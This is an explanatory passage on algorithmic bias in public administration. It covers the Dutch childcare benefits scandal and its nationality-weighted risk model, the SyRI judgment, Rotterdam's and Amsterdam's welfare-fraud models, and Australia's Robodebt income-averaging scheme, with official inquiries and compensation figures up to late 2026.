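Even full compliance would leave out some of the people in the Workday case, because the city requires impact ratios for sex, race and ethnicity but not for age or disability. A tool that rejected every applicant over 40 could still have perfect ratios if it selected men and women of every race and ethnicity at the same rate.

A more basic objection is that an impact ratio doesn't measure validity, which is how well a tool predicts who will do the job well. If an employer replaced its software with a lottery, every ratio would be close to 1.00 given enough applicants. Amazon's models reportedly gave almost random results, so a version without the bias against women might have passed an audit while still recommending unqualified people. Conversely, a lifting test for warehouse staff may select far fewer women and still measure something the job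 requires. In a lawsuit, that would be the employer's defence at the second step, but the city's audit doesn't consider it.

Under the 1978 guidelines, employers generally need evidence of validity only when a selection method has an adverse impact. A tool that doesn't work may therefore never be tested if it selects different groups at similar rates. Employers have some reason to test it anyway, since bad hires cost them money. But like lenders, they never find out how the people they rejected would have done. Narayanan's complaint that hiring vendors advertise bias audits but not independent evidence of validity is therefore serious.

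Impact ratios are still useful for showing where to investigate. A ratio of 0.67 is a good reason to ask what the tool is measuring, although a ratio of 1.00 is no evidence that it measures anything. To test whether the tool predicts job performance, an employer could hire a small random sample of applicants, including some the software advised against, and compare their scores with how well they did the job. The employer would need a measure of performance that did not just repeat managers' prejudices. With a large enough sample, the same test would show whether the tool underestimates women or older workers.

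## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (the *toeslagenaffaire*), the tax authority spent years wrongly treating thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanding back money they had already spent on childcare. Some parents lost their homes or custody of their children. A risk score helped officials choose whom to investigate, but a harsh reading of the benefits law determined the size of the debts.

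### An advance the state could reclaim in full

The Netherlands introduced childcare benefit in 2005 for parents who work or study and use registered childcare. About 583,000 households were receiving it in 2020, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The state pays up to 96% of the cost for families on low incomes and about a third for those on high incomes. It pays in advance, often before anyone has checked the application, then works out the final entitlement and reclaims any excess.

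The benefits system was easy to abuse. One criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with some cash. Politicians had been pressing the tax authority to focus on fraud since 2011, and this "Bulgarian fraud" added to the pressure. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the authority had to show that its new data-driven methods recovered enough money to pay for themselves. Officials therefore had a reason to reclaim money whether or not the parent had done anything wrong.

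The tax authority could reclaim all the benefit it had paid a parent, and stop future payments, if the childcare contract was missing a signature or the parent paid their own contribution late or incompletely. As an invented example, suppose a mother's childcare costs €20,000 a year and the benefit covers 96% of it. She receives €19,200 and must pay the other €800 herself, but can pay only €600. The tax authority could demand the whole €19,200. If it had reduced the benefit only in proportion to the unpaid €200, she would have owed €192.

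The rule cost poorer families more. A high-income family with identical childcare costs would have received about €6,700, so the same mistake would have cost it roughly a third as much.

### The risk classification model

In 2013, the tax authority began using software called the risk classification model to predict which applications were incorrect. Its developers compared past applications that the authority had classified as correct with those it had classified as incorrect. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its risk score. The model used several dozen indicators, including the number of children, and each added points according to its weight. It was "self-learning", meaning it could adjust itself as new cases came in without a programmer specifying each change.

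The software automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to an official for review, who could then label the applicant a fraudster. But the model was trained to predict incorrect applications, which can result from honest mistakes as well as deliberate lies, so a high score was not evidence of fraud.

The official received no explanation of the risk score, so they had to search the whole application for faults rather than check one suspect fact, such as the applicant's stated income, and close the file. Under such strict rules, a small fault was enough to justify a large repayment demand.

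One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model used it from at least March 2016 to October 2018, according to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision by the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, to fine the finance minister. Combined with other indicators, not being Dutch made an applicant more likely to be selected for a manual check. The indicator did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch.

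The tax authority had a legitimate use for nationality. Foreign parents can receive the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully, and the grounds for lawful residence depend partly on nationality. Checking eligibility is different, however, from treating foreign citizenship as a sign that the rest of the application is wrong. The data protection authority found that using nationality in the model was discriminatory, and that it was unnecessary because a less intrusive use of data was possible.

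The minister said the tax authority had added the indicator because of findings from earlier checks. Such findings can skew a model if officials checked some groups more than others. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Dutch and non-Dutch parents each submit 1,000 applications, and 100 in each group contain a mistake. Officials check 100 of the Dutch applications and 400 of the non-Dutch ones, chosen at random, and find about 10 mistakes and 40. If the developers count every unchecked application as correct, the model will learn that non-Dutch parents make mistakes four times as often. If they train it only on the checked applications, it will learn that the two rates are equal.

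In 2021, the Dutch government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This is hard to accept, since the score depended partly on whether a person had Dutch citizenship, which is a question about nationality. The minister had also admitted the violation to the data protection authority in September 2020.

### From selection to debt

According to Amnesty International, a high score could lead the tax authority to suspend a parent's benefit, leaving the parent to pay the full cost of childcare immediately. An official asked for more evidence, but parents who asked what was missing often got no answer. If the official decided against them, they had to repay some or all of the benefit, which could easily come to tens of thousands of euros.

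Parents whom officials had labelled fraudsters could normally ask to repay in instalments, but they lost that right if the authority also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence". It did this automatically, without checking the parent's intent, for anyone who had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000 in total. The authority used the €3,000 limit simply to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. In the invented example above, the mother who was €200 short would have exceeded both limits.

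A recent court case shows how such debts grew in one family, but not why officials selected the mother. According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the tax authority reclaimed considerable sums from her in 2007 and from 2011 to 2017. She had to repay part of the money directly, and the authority deducted the rest from new childcare benefit and from her housing, health-care and child benefits. These deductions left less money for rent and food while further demands arrived, and the family ended up in serious financial distress.

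In one case, the state accepted liability to a mother and compensated her, but told her children that a separate payment scheme had already given them what the law allowed. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague ruled that the state was also liable to the children, because it could have foreseen what eight years of reclaiming benefits would do to a family and had not taken the children's interests into account. The court called the case exceptional and said the ruling did not cover every affected child. It has not yet decided how much the children should receive.

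### The model, the fraud teams and the law

The tax authority began reclaiming benefits from this mother before the risk classification model existed, so the model cannot have caused all of her debts. It cannot have caused the whole scandal either. Tax officials also searched for organised fraud by hand, and they used nationality much more crudely than the model did.

When some people from a particular country came under suspicion, these officials would search the database for everyone with that nationality. An alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians led them to investigate all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. They treated a shared nationality or family ties as a possible sign of organised abuse, and some called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". Nextens reported that the authority stopped the benefit for half the parents at a nursery in Almere, almost all of them of foreign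 origin. The nursery's complaint was one of those that led to the data protection authority's investigation.

These manual searches could also pick out people with two nationalities. The cabinet later admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate dual citizens and non-Dutch parents. The model's citizenship indicator counted dual citizens as Dutch, so it cannot explain why they were investigated more often. Other indicators might have acted as proxies for a foreign background, but the searches are a more direct explanation.

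The all-or-nothing reading of the law determined what a family owed, regardless of how officials had selected that family. Parents could appeal, but the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for benefits disputes, accepted that reading until October 2019. If the court had required repayments to be proportionate to the fault earlier, wrongly selected families would usually have faced paperwork and a small bill. Fairer selection under the old reading would have spread the ruinous debts more evenly between Dutch and foreign parents, but honest families would still have incurred them.

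The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that, for at least two and a half years, the model made non-Dutch parents more likely to face a check, and that some of those checks probably ended in unjust debts. Nobody can count these cases without knowing how the tax authority selected each family. To measure the effect of the citizenship indicator, a researcher would also have to recalculate the old scores without it and see who was no longer selected, since many non-Dutch applicants would have scored highly anyway.

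Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal and does not claim that discrimination caused all the harm. But its main concern is racial profiling by software that neither officials nor parents could understand, and it wants a ban on self-learning algorithms in government decisions that affect people's rights. Because the model used citizenship as an indicator, Amnesty infers that the people responsible for it believed foreigners were more likely to commit fraud.

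The official inquiries focused more on how the state treated parents after selecting them than on the selection itself. In 2017 the National Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the government, criticised the tax authority's "disproportionately harsh" treatment of 232 families. An advisory committee later concluded that the authority had deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and exceeded them. The data protection authority did examine the model, but it treated algorithms and profiling as a permanent part of modern society and warned that they can discriminate unintentionally.

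Amnesty's inference about motive is plausible for officials who talked of an "Antillean nest", but weaker for the model's design. A developer could include nationality because it seemed to predict errors in past checks, without holding any view about foreigners. Using it would still be disparate treatment in American terms if the law protected that trait. The ombudsman and the advisory committee identified the main causes of the debts more accurately than Amnesty did.

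### The inquiries, the fine and the resignation

The data protection authority received a tip about nationality data in April 2017. When it questioned the tax authority that July, the tax authority said that there were no records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities and that nationality played no part in selecting people for extra checks. The head of the benefits department withdrew those statements in April 2019, conceding that they had been incorrect or incomplete.

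The investigation ended in July 2020 and found three violations. The tax authority had kept Dutch applicants' second nationalities without needing them, used citizenship in the risk model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud. In November 2021 the regulator fined the finance minister, who was legally responsible for the data, a total of €2.75 million. The fine was for the misuse of personal data and did not cover the reclaims themselves. The ministry paid it with taxpayers' money.

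Parliament appointed a committee of inquiry in July 2020. Its report that December, *Unprecedented Injustice*, attributed the harm to the whole system. Prime minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021 but stayed on as a caretaker government, and Rutte also led the next government. In February 2024, a broader parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy concluded that parliament, the government and the courts had all failed the people affected.

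No official went to prison. In 2020, the finance ministry reported its own tax authority to prosecutors over possible discrimination and unlawful demands for money. The prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation, according to a headline in the newspaper Trouw cited by Amnesty International.

### How many victims there were

In December 2020, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. It expected several thousand claimants, but eventually compensated 44,000 people. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of them had not been victims. NRC based this on internal emails and memos, and on interviews with seven people closely involved, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

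The dispute is about "stop letters", in which the tax authority warned parents that it was ending their benefit and gave them a chance to respond. The government had decided that stopping the benefit without such a letter showed bias, and that the affected parents deserved compensation. When parents said they had received no letter, the officials handling claims believed them. But the tax authority's records showed that it had sent letters to many of these parents. NRC's sources said that successive state secretaries, the junior ministers in charge of compensation, knew about the records and blocked their use. Government auditors had confirmed earlier in 2026 that the records were accurate.

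The ministry did not explicitly deny the findings. It said the records had at first seemed incomplete and that nobody could know how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file. The parents do not have to repay the money, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). At €30,000 each, 20,000 payments would come to at least €600 million. NRC also found that ignoring the warnings had delayed help for real victims.

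The figure of 44,000 is therefore the number of people the state compensated, which is different from the number it wronged. If NRC is right, at most 24,000 of them were victims. That is still several times what the government first expected, and it leaves out anyone who never applied. The lower figure is also uncertain, because a record of a letter shows that a parent had a chance to respond, but not that the tax authority considered the response fairly or that the debt was proportionate. Some parents who received letters may have had other good grounds for compensation, and only a review of their files could show how many.

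Neither total measures how many people the risk model selected. Articles that describe tens of thousands of families as victims of an algorithm treat compensation claims as records of the model's errors.

### Compensation in late 2026

Officials had finished nearly all the basic assessments of who qualified before 2026 began, according to the government's progress report of 18 September 2026 (1848.nl, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)*, 2026). Most of the remaining work concerns parents who say the standard payment doesn't cover their losses, such as a house or a business.

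About 16,000 parents were still waiting for a decision on such losses, according to *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen*, published by the Council of State on 2 December 2026. They had three ways to claim: a government scheme called MijnHerstel, a committee on actual damage, and SGH, a foundation started by Princess Laurentien. In late September the government added a fourth for parents who want an exact calculation instead of fixed amounts, but how it will work is still unclear. An official commission had advised in January 2025 having only two main routes.

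Early in 2026, the average payment for additional losses was €72,937 through SGH and €26,000 through the committee, according to parliamentary figures on 1848.nl. Some of that gap may be because parents with larger losses chose SGH.

SGH is also the main bottleneck. By the end of July, it had completed 2,880 cases and had 6,181 people in progress, according to Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel's *Leermonitor* (2026). The government wants to have made every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH was completing about 300 cases a month and would need to complete at least 675. At 300 a month, SGH would need until the spring of 2028 to finish the cases already in progress in July. A member of parliament, citing Trouw, said that parents were waiting 180 days before SGH began on their claims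 (Moinat, 2026, in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*).

The government had promised to review every case in which the authorities took children of affected families into care, but in September it emerged that the review would not go ahead for now (EenVandaag, *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*, 2026). In October the cabinet sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps, deadlines and support that parents can expect from their municipalities (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

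Parents can sue when a decision on their losses is late, but winning gains them little. The benefits agency could not say how long claims usually take, so the Council of State gives it two more weeks to decide, a deadline the court calls unrealistic. Until 3 June 2027, the agency will not have to pay a penalty for missing that deadline. The court reasoned that a penalty would not speed up decisions and might slow them down, but it acknowledged that waiving it is hard to reconcile with the parents' right to effective legal protection.

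## Welfare-fraud scoring in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

While the Dutch tax authority was scoring parents who claimed childcare benefit, other Dutch authorities were using software to look for fraud elsewhere in the welfare system. A court stopped the national government's system in 2020 without learning how it worked. Rotterdam and Amsterdam later let reporters examine the cities' own models in much more detail.

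### The SyRI judgment

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication) linked government records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. Public bodies such as a city, the tax authority and the benefits agencies could jointly ask the social affairs minister to run it. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing records. Software compared the files and gave points for each warning sign, such as a couple who claimed benefits from separate addresses but seemed to live together. Rarer signs received more points.

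If a person's points passed a threshold, an analyst reviewed the file, and the minister could issue a "risk report" marking the person as worth investigating. The authorities could keep the report for two years without telling the person it existed.

A coalition of civil-rights groups sued the state in 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The Hague District Court held that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The court accepted that fighting fraud was reason enough to link data, and that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. But the law let the authorities combine almost any kind of personal data with no independent check beforehand, and it gave people no way to find out how the system had assessed them.

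The claimants described SyRI as a self-learning system that mined data for patterns, while the state called it a "simple decision tree" that looked for discrepancies. The court could not check the state's description because the state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people might then change their behaviour to avoid detection.

The court could not establish whether SyRI discriminated. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The court saw a risk that the software would link fraud with poverty or an immigrant background, but without seeing the model it could not tell whether the safeguards removed that risk. It counted this secrecy against the state. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, by contrast, had upheld Eric Loomis's sentence although nobody outside Northpointe knew the COMPAS formula. The Dutch court still refused to order the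 state to give the claimants its models.

Rotterdam stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit, according to *SyRI risk profiling*, an account by Privacy First, one of the claimants. The city kept using its own model for another two years.

### How reporters obtained Rotterdam's model

From 2017, Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a machine-learning model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to benefit cuts or large repayment demands.

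Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked governments across Europe, including dozens of cities, for models like this one. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over the model itself, after nearly two years of requests and negotiation. It also supplied the source code and a list of the inputs, but withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts summarising each variable instead. The reporters found that the file containing the charts also held the underlying records, without names, of an estimated 12,700 people. Rotterdam said this "should not have happened".

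The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. Each of its 500 decision trees sorted people using up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman, and gave each person a value. Each new tree corrected some of the errors left by the earlier ones, and the combined values produced a score between 0 and 1. The model was trained to predict whether a past investigation had found a breach of the rules, deliberate or not.

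The training records were not representative of the city's welfare recipients. About half the people in them had broken a rule, compared with 21% of those Rotterdam investigated at random. The records included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880. Yet age was by far the most important input, and younger people got higher scores.

### Changing one trait at a time

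Because the reporters had the model, they could change a person's traits and see how the score changed, which ProPublica could not do with COMPAS. They made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and left all other inputs unchanged. They ran both copies through the model and counted how many people in each scored above the threshold for the riskiest 10%. Any difference between the two counts had to come from how the model used sex.

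Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the threshold. When the reporters changed all the inputs that measured skill in Dutch, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to score above it as people with good Dutch.

The measured disparity for parents depends on the method. In the original records, parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as expected from their numbers. When the reporters set the number of children to one in every record and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other characteristics that are more common among parents, such as having been in a relationship.

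The effects of different traits also added up. The reporters gave everybody the profile of a migrant mother, and then that of a single Dutch man. The migrant mother profile was more than five times as likely to be flagged.

The tests show that the model penalised people for their sex and their Dutch language skills, but not how often it was wrong about each group, because the reporters' records did not include the results of past investigations. Some of the altered profiles were also unrealistic, such as someone over 60 with a small child, although tests on artificial records gave mostly similar results.

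Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% better than choosing people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the accuracy data for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh. If random checks find a breach in 21% of cases, a model that is 50% better would find one in about 32%. But investigators would still go through the lives of the other 68% and find no breach.

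Rotterdam accepted the reporters' findings. It had already suspended the model in mid-2021, about two years before they published, because its own assessments had found bias it could not remove. It had changed the model's inputs four times. The city agreed that language skills were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, and said that no such model could be completely free of bias. The source code included a test for whether some groups were over-represented among high scorers, but the city confirmed that it had never used the test.

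### Designing Smart Check

Amsterdam began work on its own system, Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), in 2019, hoping to avoid such mistakes. It would screen new applications for welfare, whereas Rotterdam's model scored people already receiving it. A caseworker normally read each application and sent suspicious ones to an investigator. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republished reporting by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted software that would flag fewer applications, a larger share of which contained errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

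The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They used only 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, and left out sex, age, nationality and postcode. They also chose a type of model that shows which facts produced a score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the government's public entry on the system in the Algorithm Register, the software only selected applications to pass on. One official would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the decision.

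The city also had to choose a definition of fairness. It decided that the same share of each group's applicants should be wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would fall evenly. Lighthouse Reports calls this the false positive share, and calculated it alongside the false positive rate and other measures for the city's first model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
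| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among applicants with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, among all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Dutch applicants were worse off on the last measure, since flags against them were more often wrong. The city rejected that measure because it thought the measure reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

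The chosen measure can be equal for both groups even when applicants with nothing to investigate are more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the city had brought the false positive share down to 13.7% for both groups, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

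### The objections of benefit recipients

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, did not approve it. The city first presented the plan to the council in late 2021.

In March 2022 the council called for the experiment to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory and that the city was using algorithms on people's data without democratic control. It also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Officials dropped age and several other inputs in response, but went ahead with the experiment.

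### Testing and reweighting

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on about a year of recent applications. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model's inputs excluded nationality and sex, but it still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

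The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers used reweighting, which makes some training records count for more than others. In an invented example, the records cover 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with that label. The developers count each of the 40 labelled Western applicants as 1.25 people and each of the other 60 as 0.83. They count each of the 60 labelled non-Western applicants as 0.83 and each of the other 40 as 1.25. The labelled cases now add up to 50 in both groups. Facts that only indicate nationality no longer help to predict the label, so the new model relies on them less.

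Reweighting can make a model more or less accurate, depending on why the labels differed. It corrects caseworkers' error if they had been harder on non-Western applicants, but introduces an error if those applicants really did make more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch.

On the test data, reweighting removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The city did not try to correct other biases, and the model was still more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. But in internal tests the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city decided to try it on live applications.

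### The live pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 applications in the spring and summer of 2023, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than the old method did, and was hardly any better at picking applications that needed investigating.

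Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low. More than half the training records were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people, so the model scored ordinary applicants too high. That would explain the extra flags, but not why the bias changed direction.

Chance may have played a part. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, it would have wrongly flagged 22% more women than men, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

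The city's research platform gives a more favourable account. It says the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is more convincing on accuracy because it is based on counts of correct and incorrect flags that the city supplied. But "inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias results. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

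De Koning and some colleagues wanted about another year to improve it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because he could not rule out discrimination, and the city council agreed the following April. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Whether the testing worked or the aim was wrong

Some people think Amsterdam's precautions worked. The city tested for bias, found it and stopped within months, while the tax authority had used nationality in its risk model for at least two and a half years. They tend to regret the decision to stop. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping meant going back to caseworkers who had their own biases. Those biases were against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that Smart Check had wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. The city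 promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but postponed it several times.

Others thought the city should never have tried to predict which welfare applicants to distrust. De Zwart said the city had used every tool that responsible-AI experts recommend on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, wanted officials to deal with the rising cost of living and the suspicion that recipients face. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought elected politicians should decide what kind of profiling is justified. The city council first heard of Smart Check in March 2023, after it had been in development for years.

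The pilot can't settle whether the aim was wrong, since these critics would have objected to an accurate model too. It does show that the earlier tests were not enough, because the model had passed them. Bias aside, Smart Check also failed by the city's own standards, because it increased the number of investigations when it was supposed to reduce it.

De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. It would need similar data and would also make mistakes, but a wrong flag might only result in someone getting an unnecessary letter.

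### Sweden and France

In Sweden, an outside audit helped end a much larger system. In November 2024, Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported on a model that the social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, had used since at least 2013. The model disproportionately flagged people born abroad, people on low incomes and people without degrees, according to National Technology's *Amnesty urges Swedish authorities to stop use of discriminatory AI system*.

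The agency refused to release its code or inputs, so the reporters used data from a supervisory authority, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*. That authority had concluded in 2018 that the algorithm did not treat people equally. The official in charge of the model replied that an investigation is no disadvantage, because a person makes the final decision. But Lighthouse Reports (2024) found that parents had gone without money for essentials while they were under investigation. Sweden's data protection authority opened an inquiry in June 2025, and the agency dropped the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*.

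France's family benefits agency, CNAF, instead replaced its model in January 2026 and published the new model's source code. The agency says it left out the most sensitive inputs. Campaigners had taken CNAF to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, alleging discrimination against poor and disabled people. La Quadrature du Net, one of the campaign groups, says in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that CNAF recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects in an internal 2025 study. The group told the court that the study covered both the old and new models.

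A working group on ethics at CNAF (2025) noted that the agency would struggle to avoid a debate about random selection. Random checks would give every group the same chance of being investigated, but more people would be investigated needlessly. On Rotterdam's figures, finding 100 breaches would take about 480 investigations with random checks, compared with about 320 with the city's model, which selected people by age, sex and command of Dutch.

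## Robodebt and MiDAS: automated accusations of debt and fraud

The models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam picked out people for officials to investigate, while Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan made accusations automatically, with little investigation. Each compared two sets of records using a simple rule rather than machine learning, and the person then had to explain any difference. Someone who didn't reply ended up with a debt or, in Michigan, a finding of fraud.

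### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported when claiming benefits with tax office records of their income. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. So the software divided the total evenly across the period, a method called income averaging.

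Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income. The benefit in this invented example is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
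| Benefit she received | None claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $200 |

The software would calculate an overpayment of $400 in each of the last 13 fortnights, or $5,200 in total, although she had received what she was entitled to. If she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight, averaging would not have changed her calculated entitlement. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, warned about the method in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he said his reaction at the time was "they can't possibly have done that".

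A mismatch like this justifies asking questions, but the department made the recipient answer them, and if she did not supply enough information, it decided that she owed the money. This reversed the burden of proof, since a government claiming a debt normally has to show that it exists. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so someone who got a letter in 2016 might need payslips from a casual job five or six years earlier. LSJ, an Australian law journal, reported that by Christmas 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week.

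The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. These figures come from the judgment approving the latest class-action settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). Some of these people had been overpaid, and the department later recalculated their debts properly. The first class action had 648,000 members, but some had debts based on income details they had supplied themselves.

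### Warnings inside the government

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required calculations based on actual fortnightly income. Policy staff warned that debts based on averages might be wrong. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, received a memo stating that the plan would need new legislation. He signed the memo on 20 February and asked officials to develop the proposal.

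By 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and said, falsely, that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved it as part of a package the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

After the scheme drew heavy public criticism in late 2016, more officials raised doubts. In January 2017 Mark Gladman, a lawyer at Human Services, told a colleague that the legal arguments for averaging were "weak" and urged the department to get outside advice (InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’*, 2023). That July, a tax official asked the department to stop using tax office data unless it could give assurances about how it was using them. The same month, the barrister Peter Hanks told a conference that averaging was unlawful, and the department's general counsel sent a summary to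 its head, Kathryn Campbell (The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*).

The tribunal that heard benefit appeals also repeatedly rejected averaging. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the department went on using the method for everyone else.

By August 2018 the Department of Social Services had advice from a law firm, Clayton Utz, but did not urgently pass it to Human Services. Human Services asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for advice in August 2019. He replied in September that the government had no proper legal basis for debts based solely on averaging. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, Human Services then waited six weeks to tell Social Services.

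In November 2019, the government conceded in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case that her averaged debt was unlawful. It also stopped raising debts solely by averaging, almost five years after its own lawyers first advised on the practice.

### The Royal Commission

In August 2022, a new government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence. The commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, concluded that by the start of 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and that the government should then have abandoned or drastically changed it.

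Holmes found that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled". Morrison knew that the plan involved averaging and that his department had advised that it needed legislation. When the Cabinet proposal contradicted that advice a few weeks later, he did not ask why. He had also promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and Holmes thought that such language had encouraged officials to produce proposals to match. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

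Alan Tudge, who became human services minister in 2016, used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism of the scheme. Holmes called this an abuse of his power and said it was worse because many recipients depended heavily on his department.

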